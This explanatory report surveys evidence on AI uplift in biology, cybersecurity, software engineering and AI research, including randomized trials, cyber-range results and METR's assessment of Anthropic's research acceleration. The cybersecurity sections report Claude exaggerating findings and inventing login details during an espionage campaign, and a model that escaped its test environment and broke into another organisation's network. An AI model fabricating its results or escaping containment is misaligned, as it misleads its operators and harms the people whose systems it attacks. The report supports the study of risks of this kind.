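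On most of the tests, the best model did better alone than the novices did with AI. On one molecular biology test, it scored 49% and they scored 25%. About 83% of the AI users tried to check the models' answers, but they often lacked the knowledge to tell which ones to change. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. For these novices, trying to improve on the AI's work could lower their accuracy as well as take time.

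The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. This may show that people can contribute something on less structured questions. However, a few participants had found some of the questions online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that test early.

AI also made no clear difference on one long virology problem, where people scored 53% with it and 58% without. Everyone had received the most important paper, so the AI users had less to gain from using a model to find information. Model refusals and incomplete instructions make this result less reliable.

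AI probably helped much more in the computer trial than in the laboratory because a written test requires only an answer, while a laboratory task also requires someone to carry it out. The computer trial also gave people well-formulated questions, so they didn't have to work out what to ask. Better models can't explain the difference, because the two trials used models of roughly the same age. Refusals can't explain it either, because the models in the laboratory had no safety classifiers, and about 90% of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' trial gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. The computer trial's results therefore show how much AI can add to what a novice knows, but provide little evidence about what the novice can do with that knowledge.

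### Are novices the right people to test?

People with some training could be more dangerous than novices. They can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, and they already know how to handle the equipment, so they may benefit from a new model before novices do. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific training, and the FBI attributed the American anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher.

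The main argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. If one person in a million would attempt an attack, a country with 200 million untrained adults and 100,000 trained biologists would have, on average, 200 untrained attackers and 0.1 trained ones. A slight rise in the novices' chances of success could then matter more than a large rise in the biologists'. But the two historical cases suggest that real attackers don't come from each group in proportion to its size, so trials with both groups are useful.

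Trials with experts are harder to run. According to METR's post, experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. Experts' work may also need stricter supervision. AI companies have therefore mostly tested experts on planning, which requires no laboratory.

In an early OpenAI trial, published in January 2024, 50 people with PhD-level expertise and 50 students planned parts of a biological attack. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the pattern fits the idea that experts benefit more from a model.

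Anthropic's trials with later models found larger effects. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level experts with the model scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task as those with only the internet. In a trial for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, though even the best plans weren't fully workable.

As with Epoch AI's grading, a partial score doesn't show how many of the plans would work. Suppose a plan has ten essential parts, and each is independently correct with a probability equal to the average score. At an average score of 0.37, about 0.005% of plans would be entirely correct, and at 0.64, about 1.2% would be. That is an enormous relative gain, but almost every plan would still fail. Real errors aren't independent, and an expert may notice some of them while carrying out the plan. Still,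 a company deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold for biological risk needs to know how many plans could work, as well as how many points they earned.

Planning trials also leave out the time users would need to discover mistakes. A grader marks a flawed plan as wrong in minutes or hours, while someone who relied on it might need weeks in a laboratory to find out. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, reports a test with no human users. The model answered 43.8% of questions about laboratory protocols correctly, compared with 54% for experts. Such a test is easy to repeat with every new model, but it can't measure how much the model helps people.

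### The models of late 2026

Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and many more have followed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, so the 2025 result probably underestimates how much AI can help novices now. However, the available evidence on the newest models comes from benchmarks in which no one uses the model's advice in a lab.

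*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. An agent saw only what the laboratory knew at the time and had to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so a researcher who knows what hint to give would benefit more than a novice who doesn't. The grading treats the laboratory's decision as correct, so an agent with a better idea might lose points.

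OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. It includes failed experiments and ambiguous images, which are common in laboratories but rare in the figures of research papers. This makes it more realistic than earlier benchmarks, though the agent still receives data that someone else produced.

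*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) uses a simulator to test plans for molecular cloning, the task on which the 2025 models gave so much bad advice. The simulator stops at the first error that would block the experiment, so it can't show whether the later steps would have worked. It also can't reproduce all the variation in materials and handling. The models get only one attempt, with no scientist to answer their questions or report what went wrong. The benchmark may therefore understate the models' usefulness in a conversation and overstate how often their plans would work in practice.

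Surveys of working scientists also suggest that gains in computer work don't fully carry over to laboratory work. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but it helps them less in the laboratory.

A new trial could test how much better advice helps novices. If current models gave everyone who started the cloning task a workable plan, and manual skill stayed the same, the optimistic estimate above implies a success rate of 32% with AI and 18% without it. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 150 people in each group, roughly twice as many as in the 2025 trial.

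## Evidence from cybersecurity

In computer security, unlike in a laboratory, people often learn within seconds whether a model's advice was right, because an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) either gives its user access or doesn't. Even a beginner can see whether it worked. In such cases checking takes almost no effort, as with a computer-checked proof, and the user can rerun the model until something works.

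Other judgments still take a lot of work. A flaw may be real but harmless, and someone who knows the system has to decide how much damage it could do. A report without a working exploit may be false, and ruling out a flaw usually takes longer than demonstrating one. An attacker on a live network also risks detection with each attempt. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting the defenders. An agent that fails 30 times before it succeeds stays unnoticed 21% of the time, while one that fails 10 times stays unnoticed 60% of the time. On a test network without defenders, both would count as successes.

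### Trials of simulated attacks

There is little public evidence on how much AI helps people with security tasks. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with experts. Six focused mainly on biology, and the rest covered several fields, including cybersecurity. The experts didn't expect three of the 16 to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, each a start-to-finish chain of tasks. Half could use chatbots such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion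 rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with a technical background, but the effects on completion were generally not statistically significant.

The trial was probably too small to be conclusive. The sample-size formula from the biology trials gives about 71 people per group to detect a rise from 10% to 28%, and about 111 to detect a rise from 30% to 48%. The trial had fewer than 80 people in each half, and only some of them were novices.

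AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every task. As in the biology trial, the final result can fail to reflect help with the early steps if a later step stops almost everyone.

Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though again the difference could be due to chance. Comparing only the people who finished can also mislead, as with the unfinished tasks in METR's second trial. If AI enables slower novices to finish, their times raise the AI group's average time and hide part of the gain.

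The participants had eight hours, so time lost to bad advice, checking and refusals lowered their success rate. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. People who use public chatbots also lose time to refusals, but an attacker who has a model without safeguards doesn't. The biology trial used models without safety classifiers, so it came closer to measuring what the models could do, while RAND's trial came closer to measuring what the public products allowed.

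RAND's result was already out of date when it appeared in May. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck.

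This follow-up had no human participants, but the earlier trial provides a rough counterfactual. If almost nobody could finish the harder chains in eight hours then, and anyone who can install the agent can finish them now, the uplift on those challenges is close to the maximum. One model built on another's earlier progress on the same target, so its time and cost were lower than they would have been on a fresh one. The main change since the trial is that an agent does the work itself, whereas a chatbot's user had to carry out its advice, as somebody still has to do by hand in biology.

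In NeuroGrid, a hacking contest in November 2025, 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. Teams registered as AI-assisted or human-only rather than being randomly assigned, and those that made the effort to set up an agent may also have been more skilled or more determined.

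### Understanding a program without running it

Security analysts often have to work out what a program does without its source code, a task called reverse engineering. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 24 novices and 24 experts for 109 hours. Each participant analysed two programs and could use AI on one of them, chosen at random. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. Two researchers graded each written explanation from 0 to 8, and Basque and colleagues divided the score by the minutes spent.

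Novices earned 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, which brought them to about the experts' level. The gain is 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates. However, the paper elsewhere gives the novices' rate without AI as 0.06, which would make the gain much smaller. Hasty work can also score higher on this measure. Someone who earns 2 points in 10 minutes has a higher rate than someone who earns all 8 in an hour, even though the first person may have understood too little to find the flaw.

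The experts' rate didn't change significantly, because gains and losses roughly cancelled out. With AI, they were more than twice as fast at understanding four functions (sections of the program) that implemented well-known algorithms, but took more than three times as long on two functions that the program's designers had written specially. A study that timed only the well-known algorithms would have reported a large gain for experts.

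Three participants reported a flaw that the model had invented. Each spent at least 231% more time than average on the function where the flaw was supposed to be. The rules didn't allow participants to run the programs, so they couldn't quickly test whether a suggested flaw was real. Use of the flaw-finding feature was associated with lower scores, although people may have turned to it because they were already stuck.

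Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, later gave the same two programs to newer models working alone. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood both about as well as the best human participants, with a margin of one point out of seven. No one in the study worked with the newer models, so it is unclear whether an expert would improve their analysis or only make it take longer.

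### When AI decides what people check

Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and analysts must find the real attacks among them. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an agent that Microsoft, Bono's employer, sells for this purpose. Bono randomly divided 167 analysts into three groups. The first worked without the agent. The second saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the suspected attacks at the top of the list. The third saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had chosen it. Each analyst judged 25 emails.

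Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. This figure assumes that they skip every email the agent labels safe, which is how the product is meant to be used, but in the trial they had to judge those emails too. About 83% of the gain comes from skipping these emails. When analysts judged the whole list, the agent saved them only 11% of their time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

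The 6.5x gain also depends on the agent making no mistakes. It made none on Bono's sample of 93 emails, but only 11 of those were attacks. In Microsoft's larger internal tests, the agent caught about 80% of attacks, and about 80% of its alarms were right. With that accuracy and the same share of attacks, the gain falls to 5.0x.

Cleaning up additional missed attacks could cancel the time the agent saves. At the speeds measured in the trial, analysts without the agent need about 39 hours to review 1,000 emails, about 118 of them attacks. (The paper labels the times per email as seconds, but they add up only if they are minutes.) With the agent, analysts need about 7 hours but miss roughly 5 more attacks if we adjust for their experience, or 11 if we don't. The difference in misses could be due to chance. If it is real, the 32 hours saved are lost once each additional missed attack takes more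 than about 3 to 7 hours to clean up. Buying the agent and setting it up would also reduce the savings.

Having people also review the emails the AI labels "safe" might not help much. When Bono deliberately labelled an attack as safe, analysts who saw the label missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the agent. In the net gain formula, the false label raised *m*, the share of faults that pass review.

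More help from AI isn't always better. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), a small study of security alerts, one round of AI guidance raised people's accuracy from 65% to 87% and cut the time per alert from 187 seconds to 142. With iterative guidance, accuracy was only 65% and each alert took 183 seconds.

### How spending changes what an agent can do

AISI uses simulated networks called "cyber ranges" to test whether agents can carry out a whole attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. For each model, AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens used, up to 100 million per run.

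AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI expects performance to improve further with budgets above 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. Older models soon stopped making progress, so a larger budget mostly added expense without improving results. Since November 2025, AISI has found that new models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large. A test with a low spending limit can therefore miss much of what a well-funded attacker could get from a model.

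Even at the higher limit, a run costs little compared with an expert's time. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Twenty hours of an expert's time at $60 an hour would cost $1,200. But the model prices are per run, whether or not the run succeeds, and DeepSeek's model made less progress than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

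Repeating a run can make up for a low success rate. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. But The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. On a defended network, defenders could respond to an early failure by closing the route a later attempt would have used, so the attempts would no longer be independent.

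Average progress can also hide how often a model finishes. In a joint British and American evaluation published by NIST (2026), a US standards agency, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. An average of 28.5 could mean that every run stops just short of the end, or that six in ten runs finish and the rest stop around step 23. An attacker would get something from the final steps only in the second case.

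AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

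*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. The five hours in the headline are well below the median time and presumably refer to the fastest run.

The network had automatic protection on its machines but no staff or AI responding to alerts. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. For these reasons, the result is better evidence of the models' ability to solve hard technical problems than of their chances against a company with an active security team.

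AISI tested the models working alone, so its results don't measure uplift, or how much the models would help a human attacker. For a novice who could not otherwise attack such a network, uplift might be close to the agent's own success rate, if the novice can get the model without safeguards and doesn't interfere. But in the computer-based biology trial, novices with AI often did worse than the best model alone. An expert who could do the job in 20 hours mainly saves time, less the time spent directing the agent and checking its results. The expert might also help the agent when it would otherwise get stuck, and AISI notes that human help could improve the agent's results.

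### Ten professionals against agents on a real network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. The best agent, a version of the ARTEMIS system that Lin and colleagues had built, came second overall on a score that rewarded difficult and serious findings.

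Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false reports. The best version of ARTEMIS cost $59 an hour and submitted 11 reports, of which 9 were valid. Another version cost $18 an hour, but only 6 of its 11 reports were valid. The table shows the cost per valid finding over ten hours, assuming that a professional costs $60 an hour and that a staff member at the same rate takes an hour to check each report.

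| | Cheaper ARTEMIS | Better ARTEMIS | Average professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 11 | 11 | 7.1 |
| Valid findings | 6 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Cost per valid finding | $30 | $66 | $87 |
| With an hour to check each report | $140 | $139 | $149 |
| With someone watching the agent as well | $240 | $206 | $149 |

Checking the reports almost eliminates the agents' cost advantage. The last row adds the cost of supervision, which the hourly prices leave out. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them if they endangered the network, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the systems. Paying even one of these people $60 an hour would make both agents more expensive than the professionals.

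These calculations treat all valid findings as equally useful, although some were much more serious than others. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may submit fewer false reports, and a company that trusted an agent to work unsupervised would save the cost of watching it.

### Do attackers still have to check the results?

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for most of the work in an espionage campaign. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

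Trying a login takes only a moment, but on a live network the attempt may leave a trace. Judging whether a stolen document is important takes longer, and no automatic test can do it. Anthropic could observe how the group used Claude, but presumably not how long the operators spent checking the results, so its report is evidence that checking added work but can't be used to estimate how much.

Later incidents suggest that people no longer have to check every step. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network without human direction. In August, suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous systems against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a consulting firm that sells cyber defence, so it has an interest in presenting the threat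 as serious.

Neither incident shows whether the models still exaggerate. A false claim about a login matters less if the model tries the login itself and moves on when it fails. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses and designed experiments to test them, so they did some of the checking that the operators had to do in 2025. That works when the model can test its claim on the network, but it doesn't help an operator decide whether the stolen material is worth anything. Successful attacks are also more likely to become known than ones that failed because of a model's mistake.

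### False alarms and real flaws

Other people's AI tools can create work for open-source maintainers. The security team for curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, is small. In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about 20% of that year's security reports were worthless AI output. Only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people, often for half an hour and sometimes for up to three hours.

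If 3.5 people each spend half an hour on a report, it takes 1.75 hours of work. If one report in 20 is genuine, the team spends 35 hours for every real vulnerability. Human reporters also send mistaken reports, so AI isn't responsible for all of this work. But AI lets someone generate a plausible report in a minute and leave the checking to volunteers. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws, which had given people a reason to submit doubtful reports.

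AI tools had meanwhile helped curl. In autumn 2025, the project fixed about 50 bugs after the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list he had compiled with AI-based scanners. Most were ordinary bugs, not security flaws. A knowledgeable person using good tools evidently created far less wasted work than people who forwarded whatever a chatbot had written.

By 2026, some programmes had a much higher share of real findings. In Anthropic's scan with Claude Mythos Preview, about nine in ten of the assessed reports were real. If assessing each one also took 1.75 hours, checking would take less than 2 hours per real flaw, compared with 35 at curl. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's project involved independent security firms and one strong model, while anyone could send a report to curl.

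The total workload can be large even when few reports are false alarms. More than 4,000 reports were still waiting at the time of Anthropic's update. At the same 1.75 hours each, assessing them would take about 7,000 hours, or nearly four years for one full-time employee. Maintainers then have to write a fix for each real flaw, test it and get users to install it.

Organisations that search their own systems avoid some of this, because the people who receive the reports also know the system and can change it. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the institute's own staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its research platform. Two weeks is a lot of setup time for a single search, but some of that work may be reusable.

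## What company records and surveys show

Most randomized trials last hours or weeks, and many use tasks chosen for the trial. Software companies keep records of every code change, review and finished task for years. Nobody had to give up AI to appear in these records, so refusals can't distort them as they did in METR's second trial. But companies chose when to start using AI, and one that gets more done afterwards might have done so without it.

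### Finished work at 718 companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps managers track what their engineers do. The data cover about 300 million events, including code changes, meetings and progress on tasks, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They also include each firm's use of coding agents and of AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions.

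Chen and Stratton used a method called difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted these tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Suppose the engineers at one firm submit 100 pull requests a week before they get an agent and 135 afterwards. Over the same period, a firm without an agent goes from 100 to 112. The first firm gained 35 and the second gained 12, so the estimated effect of the agent is 23 pull requests a week.

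This is correct only if both firms would have grown at the same pace without the agent. Chen and Stratton defend the assumption by pointing out that before adopting an agent, firms have to gather information, get security and legal approval, and run a pilot. The time this takes varies a lot and probably has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. But a firm might rush an agent through approval because it has just taken on a big project, and the method would then count code that the project required anyway as part of the agent's effect. The method can also understate the effect if engineers at firms without an agent use AI through their own accounts.

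| Measure | Change with assistants | Change with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

For assistants, only the rise in commits was statistically significant. For agents, the rises in all three measures of code were statistically significant, but the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished tasks, meaning those whose code is in use.

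Pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage of production that appears in final output. If agents raised lines of code by 30% and the amount of finished work by at most 12%, the pass-through was at most 40%. For the 23% rise in pull requests, it was at most 52%. These limits are rough because the 30% and the 23% are estimates.

Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A team with 23% more pull requests needs 23% more review time if each review takes as long as before. If each review takes a hypothetical 10% longer, the team needs 35% more. Unless somebody provides that time, finished code waits in a queue, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model.

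More revisions don't necessarily mean worse software for customers, since a reviewer who sends code back has caught the fault before it reaches them. In its account of an earlier version of the research, which covered 500 companies, Jellyfish wrote that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. It also suggests other reasons why finished work hasn't increased much. Engineers may spend the time they save on testing or tidying old code, and cautious companies may use AI mainly for low-risk maintenance. Jellyfish sells software for finding bottlenecks, so it benefits if companies believe they have them. Chen and Stratton say its staff checked the paper only for confidential information.

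Chen and Stratton found no evidence that firms were finishing the same number of tasks but bigger ones. They used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and the average predicted time did not change.

Counting finished tasks accounts for most of the time that a stopwatch misses, because an hour an engineer spends on prompts, checks or repairs is an hour not spent on the next task. But missed errors can raise the count. If the faulty invoice export from the first section reaches customers, fixing it becomes a new task, and the company ends up with two finished tasks instead of one. The count also leaves out what the tools cost.

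The number of people who did the work also matters. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, but for engineers they could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. If finished work rose by 12% while the number of engineers fell by 13.8%, each engineer would have finished 30% more, the same as the rise in lines of code. It is unlikely that both numbers lie at the edge of their ranges. But a firm also gains if it finishes the same work with slightly fewer engineers.

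Finally, these estimates are averages across all of a firm's engineers, including those who never opened the agent. If half of the engineers use it, a 30% rise in the firm's code means a 60% rise per user. This is probably why Chen and Stratton's estimates are lower than those of most studies that follow individual users.

### From written code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, and uses Microsoft data to identify who had adopted which AI tool. It distinguishes autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and autonomous agents that work on a task alone and then submit a pull request.

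By 2025, a developer with no recorded use of AI tools might well have been using one privately. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. The table shows how much more developers produced at each stage after adopting all the tools.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
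| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Software releases | 1.3x |

The figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*.

These results also show that a pass-through figure means very little unless we know at which stage the gain was measured. Supervised agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Less than 3% of the gain in lines of code therefore reached a release, compared with 31% of the gain in pull requests.

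To explain the decline, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as review. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much, and people at the next stage work as hard as before, the next stage's output grows by the factor

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage grows when the earlier one grows by 1%. As before, σ measures how easily one input replaces another, in this case how well extra code makes up for a lack of review. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. The next table assumes, for illustration, that θ is 0.5.

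| Growth at the earlier stage | Growth at the next stage, σ = 0.25 | Growth at the next stage, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.21x | 1.41x |
| 10x | 1.26x | 3.16x |
| Unlimited | 1.26x | Unlimited |

With the lower value of σ, doubling the amount of code achieves most of the gain possible from more code alone. After that, only more effort at the later stages, or an AI that takes over some of that work, helps. A tool that modestly speeds up review could therefore increase releases more than one that greatly speeds up writing code.

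As Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, the formula holds effort at later stages fixed, although developers who write code faster can spend more time reviewing it. The estimate of 0.25 comes from the shrinking gains it is meant to explain, so it isn't separate evidence for a human bottleneck. The gains would shrink in a similar way if much of the extra code weren't worth releasing.

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps has grown sharply since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play, and barely at all on SourceForge, a site for open-source programs. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of the apps had almost no users. The researchers can't tell whether many of the apps are bad or good ones take longer to attract users. Building some of them may also have been a Cadillac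 task, which people did only because AI had made it easy.

A more basic worry is that developers choose when to adopt a tool. Someone who installs an agent on the first day of a new project would have written a lot of code that month anyway. Demirer and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks. As a check, they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Their estimate for autocomplete, about 40% more commits, is still higher than the gain of roughly 26% in earlier field experiments, so the matching may not have removed all the bias. They also had little data on private code, and their only measures of software quality were ratings and downloads.

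Pull requests rose 150% in the GitHub study and 23% at Jellyfish's customers. The GitHub study covers individuals who wanted the tools, while the Jellyfish data cover whole companies, where other people have to approve a change before it goes in. The size of the gain from AI coding tools therefore remains very uncertain, but in both studies the gain is smaller in the finished product than at earlier stages of the work.

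### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

An AI company's final product is a better model, so measuring how quickly its models improve is one way to tell whether AI speeds up AI research. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

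Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score on which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied.

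| Analysis of the index | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4x |

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. These assumptions matter because an index has no natural unit. If a benchmark has many problems of similar difficulty, a slightly better model may solve most of them, and its score will jump. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so there is little reason in the data to prefer 1.9x to 1.1x or 2.9x.

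METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The starting period also matters, because if Anthropic had an unusually slow year before October 2025, even ordinary progress afterwards would look like an acceleration.

Unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the newest internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x. This makes it harder to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress was otherwise as fast as before, as one could from public models alone.

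### Why a measure of output doesn't identify the cause

If Anthropic's researchers lose a week to a bug in AI-written code, or have to repeat an experiment that an agent set up wrongly, the next model arrives later or turns out worse. The pace of model improvement therefore reflects these setbacks without anyone having to time them. In this respect, it is a better measure of net uplift than lines of code.

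But the pace also reflects everything else that changed at Anthropic, including the number of researchers, the amount of computing power and the quality of their ideas. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring is harder to rule out, and one researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. By the rough formula from the section on valuable output, doubling the pace with unchanged compute takes about 3.5 times as much research labour. If Anthropic had 50% more researchers than it would have had at its earlier growth rate, AI would only have to make each of them 2.4 times as productive. With twice as many researchers, 1.8 times would be enough.

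METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. At 80%, AI would account for a pace of about 1.7x if the total rose from 1x to 1.9x, or about 1.3x if the total rose only to 1.4x.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed its Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The policy requires a doubled pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI, so Cotra's claim depends partly on whether a doubling counts when AI caused only four fifths of it.

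Cotra also estimates how much more researchers must get done to produce the doubled pace. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If training compute didn't grow any faster, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers need to get four to nine times as much done. Cotra suggests that they now need to get around ten times as much done, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

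In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra thinks this fits surprisingly well, but both numbers are very loose. Staff answered the polls with emoji reactions in a chat program. And if algorithms were improving only 1.5 times as fast as before, the square-root rule would require an increase of 2.25x, which is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5x from the growth in code.

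The index also doesn't measure how much customers gain, because it accounts for the checking and fixing that Anthropic's researchers do to build a model but not the checking and fixing customers do when they use it.

### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to indicate where a redaction mattered. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other companies develop AI faster.

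Readers can see the benchmark trend and judge whether 1.9x is a fair summary of it. But they have to trust METR on the claim that AI is the main cause, because most of METR's reasons are redacted. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

An episode from August suggests why outside access is still worth having. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in its private report and called it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

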